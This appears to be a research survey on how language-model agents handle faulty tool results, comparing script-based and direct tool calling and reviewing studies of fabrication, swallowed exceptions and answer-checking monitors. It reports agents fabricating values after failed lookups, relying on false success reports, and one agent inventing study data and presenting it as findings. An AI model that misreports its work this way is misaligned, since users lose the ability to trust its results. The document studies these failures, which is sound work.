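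This does not mean that a quarter of all scripts contain silent data errors, because the strict scoring also penalised differences in format and some questions were ambiguous. When the researchers examined 50 failures from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they found that the models had confused similar fields, such as three versions of a hotel room's name, and taken a value from the wrong record. No model reviewed the code's output before it counted as the answer, whereas a model in an agent might have noticed an implausible result. Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be more visible.

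The model's instructions to check that a field exists and has a value before using it probably helped keep crashes rare. Code that follows these instructions does not crash on a missing field, but it may leave out the record without reporting the gap.

Some of the researchers' reference solutions skip records that cause errors. The code that lists hotels with free parking, for example, catches any exception and moves on to the next hotel. This is sensible if the parking field is optional. But if a record were damaged, the reference answer would omit that hotel without comment, and a model's script that did the same would be marked correct. A script that added "one hotel's record could not be read" would break the instruction to return only the requested data, and exact matching would probably mark it wrong.

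### Company figures and coding agents

Anthropic's evaluations agree with the independent studies, but the company sells the product, and its documentation only briefly summarizes the results. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic reports that programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Each turn in that test needs only one or two sequential calls, so a script has little to combine.

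The reported gain is larger for web research. Anthropic says that adding programmatic calling to basic search tools improved performance on benchmarks such as BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%. Search results are messier than mock data, so these tests may contain some natural faults. If so, the 11% gain already reflects any loss from silent errors. Anthropic does not say how many silent errors occurred, or whether the model admitted uncertainty when a search went badly.

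The best-known figure, a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes from a worked example in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, not a benchmark. The example is about loading only the tools a task needs and does not measure accuracy. A 2026 study by Felendler and colleagues, which Rai cites, also found savings in tokens and time, and a larger attack surface.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compares coding agents that have their usual set of tools with agents that have only a single tool for running code. The researchers tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on calculation tasks and on changes to existing software. Pass rates differed by less than three points, but costs varied more. For Claude Code, the code-only version cost 24.6% less on calculations and 14.4% more on software changes. The increase was not statistically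 significant, and the researchers traced it to tasks where runs failed.

These agents worked mostly with local files, which they could print and read at any time, so the study has little bearing on results from an outside service. Yang and colleagues did have to guard against a silent error in their own scoring. They ran hidden tests on each agent's work and recorded a failure if the test software found no tests to run, because an empty set of tests could otherwise have counted as a pass.

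### What accuracy on working tools leaves out

These studies give good reason to think that capable models can do useful work without reading every tool result. They also count against the idea that direct calling is a safe default, since models skip calls and misread long replies. But the scores come almost entirely from tasks where the tools worked. If f is the share of tasks in which a tool returns faulty data, overall accuracy is:

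overall accuracy = (1 − f) × accuracy with working tools + f × accuracy with faulty tools

The studies estimate accuracy with working tools but not with faulty ones, and the fault rate, f, depends on the service. To illustrate why the missing measurement matters, suppose that scripts were 50 points less accurate than direct calls whenever a tool returned bad data (an invented figure). Scripts' 2.5-point advantage with Gemma in Rai's test would disappear if about 5% of tasks had a fault, and their 13.4-point advantage with Qwen would disappear at about 21%. If scripts handled faults at least as well as direct calls, their advantage would remain at any fault rate.

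Even a complete accuracy figure would not distinguish reported failures from silent ones. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks, but one reports its ten failures and the other presents ten wrong answers as correct. Both score 90%, but a user of the second agent has to check all 100 answers to find the wrong ones. To tell the agents apart, a benchmark would have to record whether the script's printed output contained a sign of failure and whether the model told the user about it. None of these comparisons reports both.

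Rai's experiment without return-shape descriptions comes nearest to testing a fault, because the script had to handle a result whose form had not been described to the model. Qwen's success there does not show that it would cope with a service that renames a field and leaves the old description in place. A missing description is evident from the prompt, so the model can print a sample before continuing, but an outdated description gives no sign that anything has changed.

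## Experiments that feed agents faulty tool results

In 2026 several groups measured how agents respond to failing tools by using fault injection, in which software replaces some of a tool's results with errors or bad data. In the experiments described here, the faulty results entered the model's context, so the figures apply to direct tool calling, and any conclusion about scripts is an inference.

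Some fault benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the task. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on tasks where a tool malfunctioned but the agent could still get the right answer, for instance by retrying. The best model solved 51.3% of the tasks. Other groups also looked at how the agent reported the failure.

### A single lookup that fails

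*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,024 test items about fictional company systems such as banking, staff records and stock control. Each item asks for one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The software forces the model to call the tool and returns a result that cannot answer the question. The model may call again on its next two turns, but it gets the same result each time. The only correct response is to say that the lookup failed.

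A second model then gives each response one of four labels:

- **Honest report:** the model withholds the value and blames the failed lookup.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the model withholds the value but gives a false reason, for example that it can't access account balances, when the tool exists to do exactly that.
- **Hedged:** the model gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable.
- **Fabrication:** the model gives a value without a warning. It may invent one, such as $4,182.30, or pass on the garbage it received ("The current balance is #Zx!!").

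The dishonest rate is the number of fabrications and unfaithful refusals divided by the number of trials. Sethi and colleagues calculated it for the 688 items that ask for something the tool claims to provide. On the other 336, a model's statement that it has no access to the value may be true.

When a short prompt of the kind a company might use told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 97 of 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The dishonest rate was 10.17% without that instruction. It was 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, but that figure comes from a simpler test and isn't directly comparable. The judge found only one hedged answer in 5,111 responses.

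The type of failure affected the rate of dishonest responses far more than the prompt did. With the company-style prompt, there were no dishonest responses in the 172 trials where the result carried an error status, as it did for server errors and timeouts. For the six types of failure where the result indicated success, the rate averaged 18.8%, ranging from 3.5% for truncated results to 45.3% for redacted ones.

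The 45.3% may include answers such as "the balance is [REDACTED]", which count as fabrications under this definition. The published rates don't separate them from invented balances. Such an answer is poor, but it is not a silent data error, because the user can see at once that something is wrong. The rate for truncated results is low because the model could see that the requested value was missing. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before that value.

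Nearly all the detailed results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family, and models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Sethi and colleagues checked the judge against a single human annotator on only 30 responses, with 94.4% agreement on the items that counted. They also ran three other models under three of the prompts, and the instruction to rely on the tool's value increased fabrication in all three models, by 6 to 17 points. The rates varied between the company systems, so the 14.10% has a wide margin of error, from about 8% to 21%.

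### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues then added a prompt instruction that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED if the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 (0.87%). The instruction improved 92 responses and made one worse.

Telling the model only to verify the result helped less, leaving 4.51% or 6.54% of responses dishonest depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be told what it can do instead of answering. That is plausible, but the instruction that named an alternative also listed empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, which are most of the faults in the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. The effect was smaller in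 other settings. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on a set of systems the researchers had held back for testing.

Since every result in the benchmark was unusable, a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. So the benchmark can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject good data.

The model would have to fill in the status line from the script's printed output. In the sales example, "Top region: West with $120,000 in revenue" looks like a usable value, so a careful model would write OK in all four silent cases. The instruction might work better if it required the script to print a status for every call, or if the surrounding software enforced one.

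### Faults in longer tasks

Most agents do more complex work than a single lookup. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks, where the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work on real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each task has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails.

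The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent tried again. The other six persisted: denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, malformed output, partial results and a command that ends in an error. Four models each completed 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in total. The agents could run Python on the command line, but each faulty tool result went into their context.

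| | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4** | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| **All four** | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Fabricated" is broader here than in Sethi's study. It covers any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, including arithmetic errors. The table includes only runs with faults, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the same models give when every tool works.

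Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate is a poor predictor of how it behaves when it fails.

Partial results were the most dangerous fault, with 38.3% of runs ending in fabrication. In one case a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. The 38.3% is, if anything, too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault there was nothing to remove or distort. Denied permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to an honest report of failure in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the model explains.

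Sethi's 3.5% for truncated results and Kaynar's 38.3% for partial ones are compatible, because some missing data is easier to notice. An account balance that has been cut off is plainly absent, but a script can still compute a total from a table with half its rows. North's 100 rows in the sales example are of the second kind.

In a further test, Kaynar and colleagues injected a fault at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after a valid but empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial. For the smallest Llama model, it barely changed (37% against 33%), so a clear error message doesn't stop every model from fabricating.

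### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often after a series of failed retries, even though they had fewer steps left to find an answer. When faults persisted, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and honestly reported failure in 82.2%. Those that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7%. The researchers attribute fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when first receiving it and builds its answer on it.

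The retry figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A partial result doesn't visibly fail, so most runs with partial results fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Among runs where permission was denied or a login was missing, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

The runs with partial or malformed data are more direct evidence. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The lack of retries suggests that agents seldom suspected the data, though some may have noticed the problem and gone to another source. It did not itself cause the wrong answers, because repeating the call would have returned the same bad data.

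Reasoning helped agents notice faulty results. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial results. The share of correct answers did not change, so the added fabrications replaced honest failures. When a script processes the data, the model can reason only while writing the code or after seeing the printout, not between receiving a result and using it.

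Instructing agents never to fabricate reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%. The instruction worked best on explicit errors, where fabrication after a permission denial fell from 15% to 6%, but on partial results the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. Once an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether its main figures appear in any tool result, and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the model checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

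With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code was important because an early version that only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The benefit was also uneven. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

When tool results were partial, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because no error had appeared. Recalculating a total from the same half of the rows gives the same wrong total. A monitor for scripts could check the raw results in the host application, but it would have the same weakness. In the sales example, it would confirm West's correct figure of $120,000 and miss the fault in North's figure.

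### Noticing and recovering

An agent usually has to notice a fault before it can recover, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and recovery separately. Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patel's comparison of scripts and direct calls also used. The tasks took place in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel service and a trading platform. In each faulty run, one call either failed because of a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an entry. Later calls worked normally. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, including runs without faults, and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

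A judge model read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there was a fault. It judged that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Some of the 58.8% may therefore be complaints unrelated to the injected fault. The judge's labels matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the trials both had labelled.

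Kraishan defined recovery as leaving the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 60.4% after a wrong value and about the same after a timeout or a renamed parameter. Only losing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

Wrong values can do harm that these experiments don't measure. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing the environment. An agent could misstate a balance and still count as fully recovered. Rai's benchmark of scripts would also miss such an error, because it scored only the state of a mock company.

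Noticing a fault was only loosely related to recovering from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% where they didn't. After adjusting for the type of fault, Kraishan found that noticing was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant after also adjusting for the model.

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than standard models from the same family, by 9.3 points. This may be compatible with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that written reasoning reduces fabrication, because they changed one setting within each model, while Kraishan compared different models and counted only what the agent wrote. A reasoning model that noticed a fault and worked around it without saying so would count as having missed it.

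Kraishan also told two Claude models to briefly check every tool result. They noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Sethi's status line had a large effect, but in that test the model had only one result to inspect and the fault was easy to see. An agent partway through a longer task has to remember what the value should be.

### Whether the agent ever sees the evidence

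An agent that repeats a false value may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SSCBench* that standard fault experiments do not distinguish these cases. They ran five models through simulated retail and airline tasks, with 1,191 faulty runs in all, and recorded when each model first saw evidence that contradicted the fault.

In one of the four faults, the agent changes a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the software has blocked the change. Rereading the booking would reveal this. In 101 of 141 runs in the main analysis, the agent relied on the false report. It had reread the unchanged booking before doing so in 17 of those runs, reread it only afterwards in 27, and never reread it in 57.

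GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. The figures for all five models add up to 57 runs in which the agent saw this evidence in time. The agent still relied on the false report in 17 of those runs (30%), and it did so in all 84 runs without timely evidence. Relying on the report is close to inevitable in those 84 runs, since an agent that has seen only "success" has no reason to doubt it.

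He and colleagues also removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. Without it, agents reread the booking in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. They don't claim that the missing evidence alone caused the increase. Still, the result shows that a small change to a tool's interface can determine whether an agent sees a fault.

Another fault moved a return flight to an earlier date. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs, even though they could see the outbound flight that contradicted it in the same tool result. One line of code comparing the two dates could have caught the error every time.

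An experiment on scripts that process tool results would also have to record what each script printed. Otherwise, researchers might blame a model for ignoring evidence that was never in its context.

### From results the model reads to results it does not

In all three studies that compare signalled and unsignalled failures, agents handled the signalled ones better. A script can turn a signalled failure into an unsignalled one, as the sales script did when it stored 0 in place of North's timeout message. Sethi's figures suggest that the model would almost certainly have reported the timeout if it had called the tool directly. This loss of error messages is the main reason to expect worse reporting when agents use scripts.

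The unsignalled failures in these experiments may understate the problem, because they usually left some trace in the model's context, such as a placeholder or a missing field. More than 80% of responses to Sethi's unsignalled failures were not dishonest. After a swallowed exception, the printout may contain no trace. *SSCBench*'s 84 runs without timely evidence are closer to this situation, and the agent relied on the false report in all of them.

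*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the empty output as a sign of success and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared only at step 23.

The rates of dishonesty do not carry over to scripts, because Sethi's models had the bad result in their context when they answered. A model that sees only a normal-looking printout may be mistaken rather than dishonest. Hiding results from the model could therefore increase the number of wrong answers while reducing the share that counts as dishonest.

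These experiments also didn't include any code that hid the fault, so none of them tests whether a model warns the user about error handling it wrote.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave open models the same feedback on a failed call in different parts of the conversation and found that its position affected what they did next. When a temporary error stayed in the tool result, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. Restating the error in a new user message, with advice added, raised success on visible errors in another benchmark by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Woo and colleagues did not test script output, but a model might well respond differently to a Python error in a printout than to the same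 failure in a tool result.

### Faults that a script would expose

A script can also expose a hidden fault by crashing on it. Suppose a script looks up the balances of 50 accounts and prints only their total, and one lookup has one of Sethi's faults. The script parses each reply as JSON, reads the balance and adds it to the total, without catching exceptions. The last column of the table is based on how Python behaves and is not an experimental result.

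| Fault in one lookup | Dishonest responses when the model read the result | What the script would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Server error or timeout** | 0% | Crash, if the error reply contains no value |
| **Redacted value** | 45.3% | Crash, because Python can't add text to a number |
| **Corrupted value** | 23.3% | Crash, because "#Zx!!" without quotation marks isn't valid JSON |
| **Outdated value** | 18.6% | Print a wrong total |
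| **Missing field** | 14.0% | Crash, because the field doesn't exist |
| **Empty result** | 8.1% | Crash, if the data field is null |
| **Truncated reply** | 3.5% | Crash, if the reply breaks off in the middle of the JSON |

The script would expose every fault except the outdated value, including the redacted one that produced the most dishonest responses when the model called tools directly. A crash also gives the model a chance to recover. *SpatialClaw* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, returns each Python error to the agent, which can then correct its code and continue.

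The same script would still fail to detect truncated tables and amounts in the wrong currency. *RubricRefine* (2026) lists mismatched units, time zones and currencies among the errors that remain when capable models write code to call tools.

A script that expects a bare number may crash when the number gains a unit, while a model reading the result could easily pick out the number. In Tian's benchmark, all twelve models did best on results that had changed only in form, for example by gaining a unit or moving to another field. The best model solved 75.0% of these tasks.

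No published experiment appears to have injected the same faults under direct and programmatic calling. The nearest comparisons concern tool results that the software saves as files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites one study in which saving search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of model and agent software, and another in which files helped when the material was far too large for the context. Neither finding is about faulty results, and the model can still read the files if it chooses.

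Until someone runs the matched experiment, Sethi's eight fault types give a rough idea of how much depends on the code. If all eight are equally common, a model that reads the results responds dishonestly to 14.1% of the faults. The script without exception handling would produce a total with no sign of failure for one of the eight types (12.5%), assuming that the model reports every crash. If the script instead caught every exception and counted the missing balance as zero, it would do so for all eight. The whole difference between 12.5% and 100% comes from a few lines of error handling, which the model writes. Real tools won't produce these faults in equal numbers, though, and an error in one balance may be too small to matter.

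## Studies of how models write error handling

Most counts of bad error handling in model-written code come from agents' contributions to public software projects. None of these studies counts it in scripts written for programmatic tool calling. Tests in which a model writes code to analyse files with missing or contradictory data are closer to that use.

### Swallowed exceptions in agents' code

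Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files attributed to coding agents with 955 files by people, matched by programming language and size. All came from public GitHub projects. A scanner searched the code for patterns that can hide a failure. In Parris's example, a function tries to save data, logs a warning if that fails, and returns the status "ok" either way.

One of the scanner's checks looks for broad exception suppression, meaning code that swallows or neutralises exceptions. It produced 263 findings in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones, or about 28 and 19 per 100 files. A pilot with 300 agent files and 300 human files had given almost the same ratio (61 to 43). But the agents did no worse on the two checks most closely related to substituted values. The scanner found 33 scattered fallbacks in the agents' files and 35 in the human ones. It also found 30 return values in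 the agents' files, and 32 in the human ones, that make it hard to tell "nothing there" from "the lookup failed".

The paper's headline result, 1.8 times as many high-severity findings in agents' files, includes every kind of problem the scanner detects, not only swallowed exceptions. Parris gives no margin of error for the exception counts and acknowledges that some of the flagged code may be intentional. The same person proposed the theory, built the scanner and ran the comparison.

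A much larger study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), points the other way. It examined more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java and lists improper exception handling among the traits of human code. The human samples were functions from GitHub, and three models wrote new versions from the descriptions alone. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extends the study to 787,562 pairs of functions and reports that the models' functions had about half the lines and half the branching of the human ones.

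That difference in length may explain much of the disagreement. A function half as long has fewer places to catch an exception, well or badly, so a count per function favours the models, whereas Parris compared files of similar size. Neither study measures the share of possible errors that the code hides, which matters most here. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) doesn't either. It reports that exception handling accounted for 11.6% to 16.75% of the bugs in Java code from five models, with no human comparison.

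An average over "AI code" can also hide large differences between products. Parris took the agents' files from AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection and found that developers later reverted 6.1% of the changes they had accepted from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from the coding agent Devin, and 11.5% of those from humans. Kraishan didn't measure exception handling, but it could easily vary as much. Those pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are well behind today's.

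Bad error handlers can survive in agent-written code because tests rarely reach them. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests and found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested kind of code. Tests missed up to 81% of it in Python and up to 86% in Java.

### Why a single-run script is different

Code in a long-lived project has requirements that a script written to answer one question does not. For example, a web service should keep running when one request fails, so its developers may want a broad error handler. A script that only reads data can stop on an error without harming anyone.

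Whether a handler hides an error also depends on where the code runs. Parris's example logs a warning, which on a server may go to a file nobody opens. In a script for programmatic calling, Python would by default send the warning to standard error, where the model would see it, so the exception would not count as swallowed.

Other differences make the single-run script riskier. Nobody reviews or tests it before it runs, whereas reviewers can remove bad handlers from a pull request. The repository figures could therefore be too high or too low for agents' scripts, and they are best read as evidence that models write such handlers.

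A script can falsely report success even if it has no error handler. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes model-written data-processing scripts that loaded and analysed a dataset and printed a success message, but never saved the result. The fault came to light when the next program in the chain failed because the file didn't exist. If the chain had ended with the success message, the model would have received no sign that the message was false.

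### Analysing data with something missing

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on spreadsheets and other data files. They created 1,205 unanswerable tasks by taking questions the files could answer and damaging the files so that they no longer could. In some tasks they deleted a necessary column or file, or blanked out the values. In others they inserted contradictory records or gave two different columns the same heading.

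Eight models worked on these tasks in a sandbox with Python and a command line. Another model judged whether each response refused to answer, or asked for clarification, for the right reason. A response counted as a partial refusal if it recognised the problem but still offered a speculative answer.

GPT-5.5 did best, but it did not refuse, even partially, in 67% of cases on one source dataset and 70% on the other. The rates were 80% and 84% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the worst single result was 96%, from a small Qwen model. Shi and colleagues examined failures on one of the datasets and found that 74.8% were silent, meaning that the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem.

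The models detected missing information far more often than contradictions. On a scale where a full refusal scores 100% and a partial one 50%, they averaged 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when it conflicted. Deleted columns were among the easier faults to detect, probably because they tend to crash the code. In contrast, a script will add two contradictory sales figures for the same day without raising an exception.

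By default, pandas, the usual Python library for tables, leaves blank cells out of sums and averages. A script can therefore drop bad records without any error handling, and a model checking its own code for swallowed exceptions would find nothing.

This test resembles programmatic tool calling more than the repository studies do, because the data sit in files and the model sees only what its code prints. It is easier in one respect, since the models could open the files and print as much as they liked before answering, while a tool's reply may be gone once the script ends. Shi and colleagues don't report how many silent answers came from a handler or a default value and how many came from a choice the model made after seeing the gap. They also don't compare the models with humans.

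In a separate set of tasks, Shi and colleagues changed the files without changing the right answer. Replacing a column heading with a synonym did comparatively little damage, presumably because the models could look at the new heading. The renamed revenue field in the sales example did harm because the model wrote the script before seeing the data. The most damaging change for all eight models was adding rows explicitly marked as not being real observations. Code that adds up a column includes these rows unless the model filters them out.

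Models sometimes substitute a value even when their input shows that the requested one is missing. In one task in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent had to use a column called "Company eye" that did not exist on the web page. It picked "Company" instead, although it could have reported the task as impossible. That test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of earlier studies on weight gain. A web tool reported that it couldn't read one study's figures because they were in images. The agent then wrote a script that filled in the group averages from a few qualitative remarks and an assumed baseline of about 2,800 grams. It called these numbers reconstructions in the comments of the script, which a user might never open, but reported the resulting effects and their confidence intervals as findings.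 The paper describes fabrication of this kind as rare.

A benchmark that scores only the answer can reward replacing missing values with zero. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, removed values from tables and recalculated the correct answer as if each missing value were zero. They separately scored whether the model acknowledged the gap. A script that silently replaced blanks with zero would get full marks for accuracy and none for acknowledgement.

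### Queries that compute something else

A database query can also run without errors on complete data and compute the wrong thing. Suppose an analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that a query could use total revenue or include the trial accounts and still return a plausible region.

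Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries in SQL, the standard database language, for 100 questions from the database benchmark BIRD Mini-Dev. In one version, the model wrote the query straight away. In another, it first summarised the steps in words. In the third, it first filled in a structured plan, which the researchers call a contract, listing the tables, filters and calculations the query would use.

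The audit compared each query with the benchmark's reference query. Software broke the reference query into operations, such as joining tables, filtering, grouping and averaging, and failed any query with a critical mismatch. It also failed queries that didn't run or that violated the model's own contract.

| Out of 100 questions | Query straight away | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
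| **Query ran** | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| **Answer was correct** | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| **Query passed the audit** | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| **Answer was correct but query failed the audit** | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Dutta and Moharir emphasise the last row, which shows that between 45.8% and 59.1% of the correct answers came from queries that failed the audit. Some of these answers may have been right by luck and could go wrong when the data change. The margins of error are very wide because there were so few correct answers. For the contract version, the true rate could be from about 26% to 67%. The audit also fails some valid queries because it can't recognise every equivalent way of writing them.

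The other rows show a bigger problem with the audit. Across the three versions, 183 of the 249 queries that ran returned a result that didn't match the reference. The audit passed 91 of those 183 (50%) and 31 of the 66 correct ones (47%). It was no more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, so it would have been useless as a warning, at least here.

The 183 queries are more relevant to silent data errors because each ran without an error and returned something, so a script that printed the result would have shown the model nothing unusual. The number is probably inflated, since the benchmark's questions can have more than one defensible answer and the researchers deliberately used a simple setup that scored far below systems built for the task. The cause also differs from a swallowed exception, because the database worked and the model translated the question wrongly.

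### Possible causes

One explanation is that models copy the habits of the programmers whose code they learned from. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that an early OpenAI coding model made mistakes similar to those of human programmers. Cotroneo and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing low-quality functions from the training data improved the code a model wrote. But that experiment used a general code scanner to measure quality, and nobody appears to have tested whether removing only the bad exception handlers would make models write fewer of them.

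In Parris's comparison, agents swallowed more exceptions than people did, which copying alone would not explain. Parris suggests that training is responsible. When people rate a model's code, they rate a crash lower than a program that finishes with a degraded or wrong result, so the model may learn to avoid crashing. This explanation is plausible but untested. Parris proposes testing it directly by comparing a model before and after training on human ratings.

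Parris's own figures only partly fit the theory. If training rewarded any output over a crash, one would also expect more fallbacks and ambiguous return values in the agents' files, but the counts were about equal. The agents may also have worked on tasks that needed more exception handling than the human programmers' tasks did.

Raters might also reward code for looking careful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a coding guideline that recommends elaborate exception handling as "a hallmark of production-ready code". The guideline's sample function looks up a user, and it logs an error and returns None both when the user doesn't exist and when the database is down, so the calling code can't distinguish the two cases. A model that had learned to please this guideline's readers would write handlers that look thorough but discard the most useful information,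 the reason the call returned None.

The available evidence suggests that asking for robust code makes models less likely to hide errors. *RobuNFR* (2025) tested models on programming tasks with added requirements such as error handling. In one failure, a check that the model added to a triangle function raised an exception where the task called for a return value. Shi and colleagues report that warning models about possible damage to the data improved their refusal scores considerably, though the scores stayed low. Neither study tested whether a plain request to "make it robust" leads to more swallowed exceptions.

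### When catching an error is right

A script that makes 100 calls should not lose 99 good results because one call timed out, so a model is often right to catch errors in such a script. A scanner that counts broad handlers doesn't measure whether they handle those errors well.

A script that catches an exception can either hide the failed item or report it. Suppose a script adds up 100 invoices and one lookup times out. If it counts that invoice as zero and prints "Total: $48,200", it has swallowed the error. If it prints "Total of 99 invoices: $48,200. Not loaded: invoice 371 (timeout)", the model can retry that call or tell the user what is missing.

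The model can sometimes also say how much the gap matters. If no invoice exceeds $5,000, the full total must be between $48,200 and $53,200, which may be precise enough. But 99 paid invoices are not enough to establish that every customer has paid.

Programming tools can make it easier to write code that reports failures instead of hiding them behind substitute values. *LACUNA* (2026), a system that lets programs call on a model to write code as they run, has a function that returns either the requested value or a description of what went wrong. The calling code can then handle the failure immediately, without a substitute value. The paper also warns that a handler around a large block catches failures from calls nested inside it, including failures the handler's author didn't anticipate. This is a reason to give each call its own handler in a script with many tool calls.

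Falling back on another source needs similar care. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes an agent's code for collecting flint in Minecraft. If the usual mining function was unavailable, the code tried to dig directly, which bypassed the system's normal failure reporting. After an automated review recommended that the code "fail loudly", the revised version reported the missing function instead. A fallback that fetches the same invoice from a backup database may be sound, but the printout should name the backup because its records could be out of date.

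Even a script that reports its failures can give a biased result if the failures aren't random. If large invoices take longest to load, they are the most likely to time out, and the average of the remaining invoices will be too low. A count of failures wouldn't reveal this, but a list of the missing invoices might if the model or the user knows which customers place the biggest orders.

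## Records from live APIs and deployed agents

Researchers chose which faults to inject in the fault experiments, so the results can't show which faults real tools produce or how often. Records from live services and working agents give some idea of both. Nearly all of these records concern direct tool calling or ordinary software, and none measures programmatic tool calling, but they describe the data and commands a script would have to handle.

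### Services that misread a query and report success

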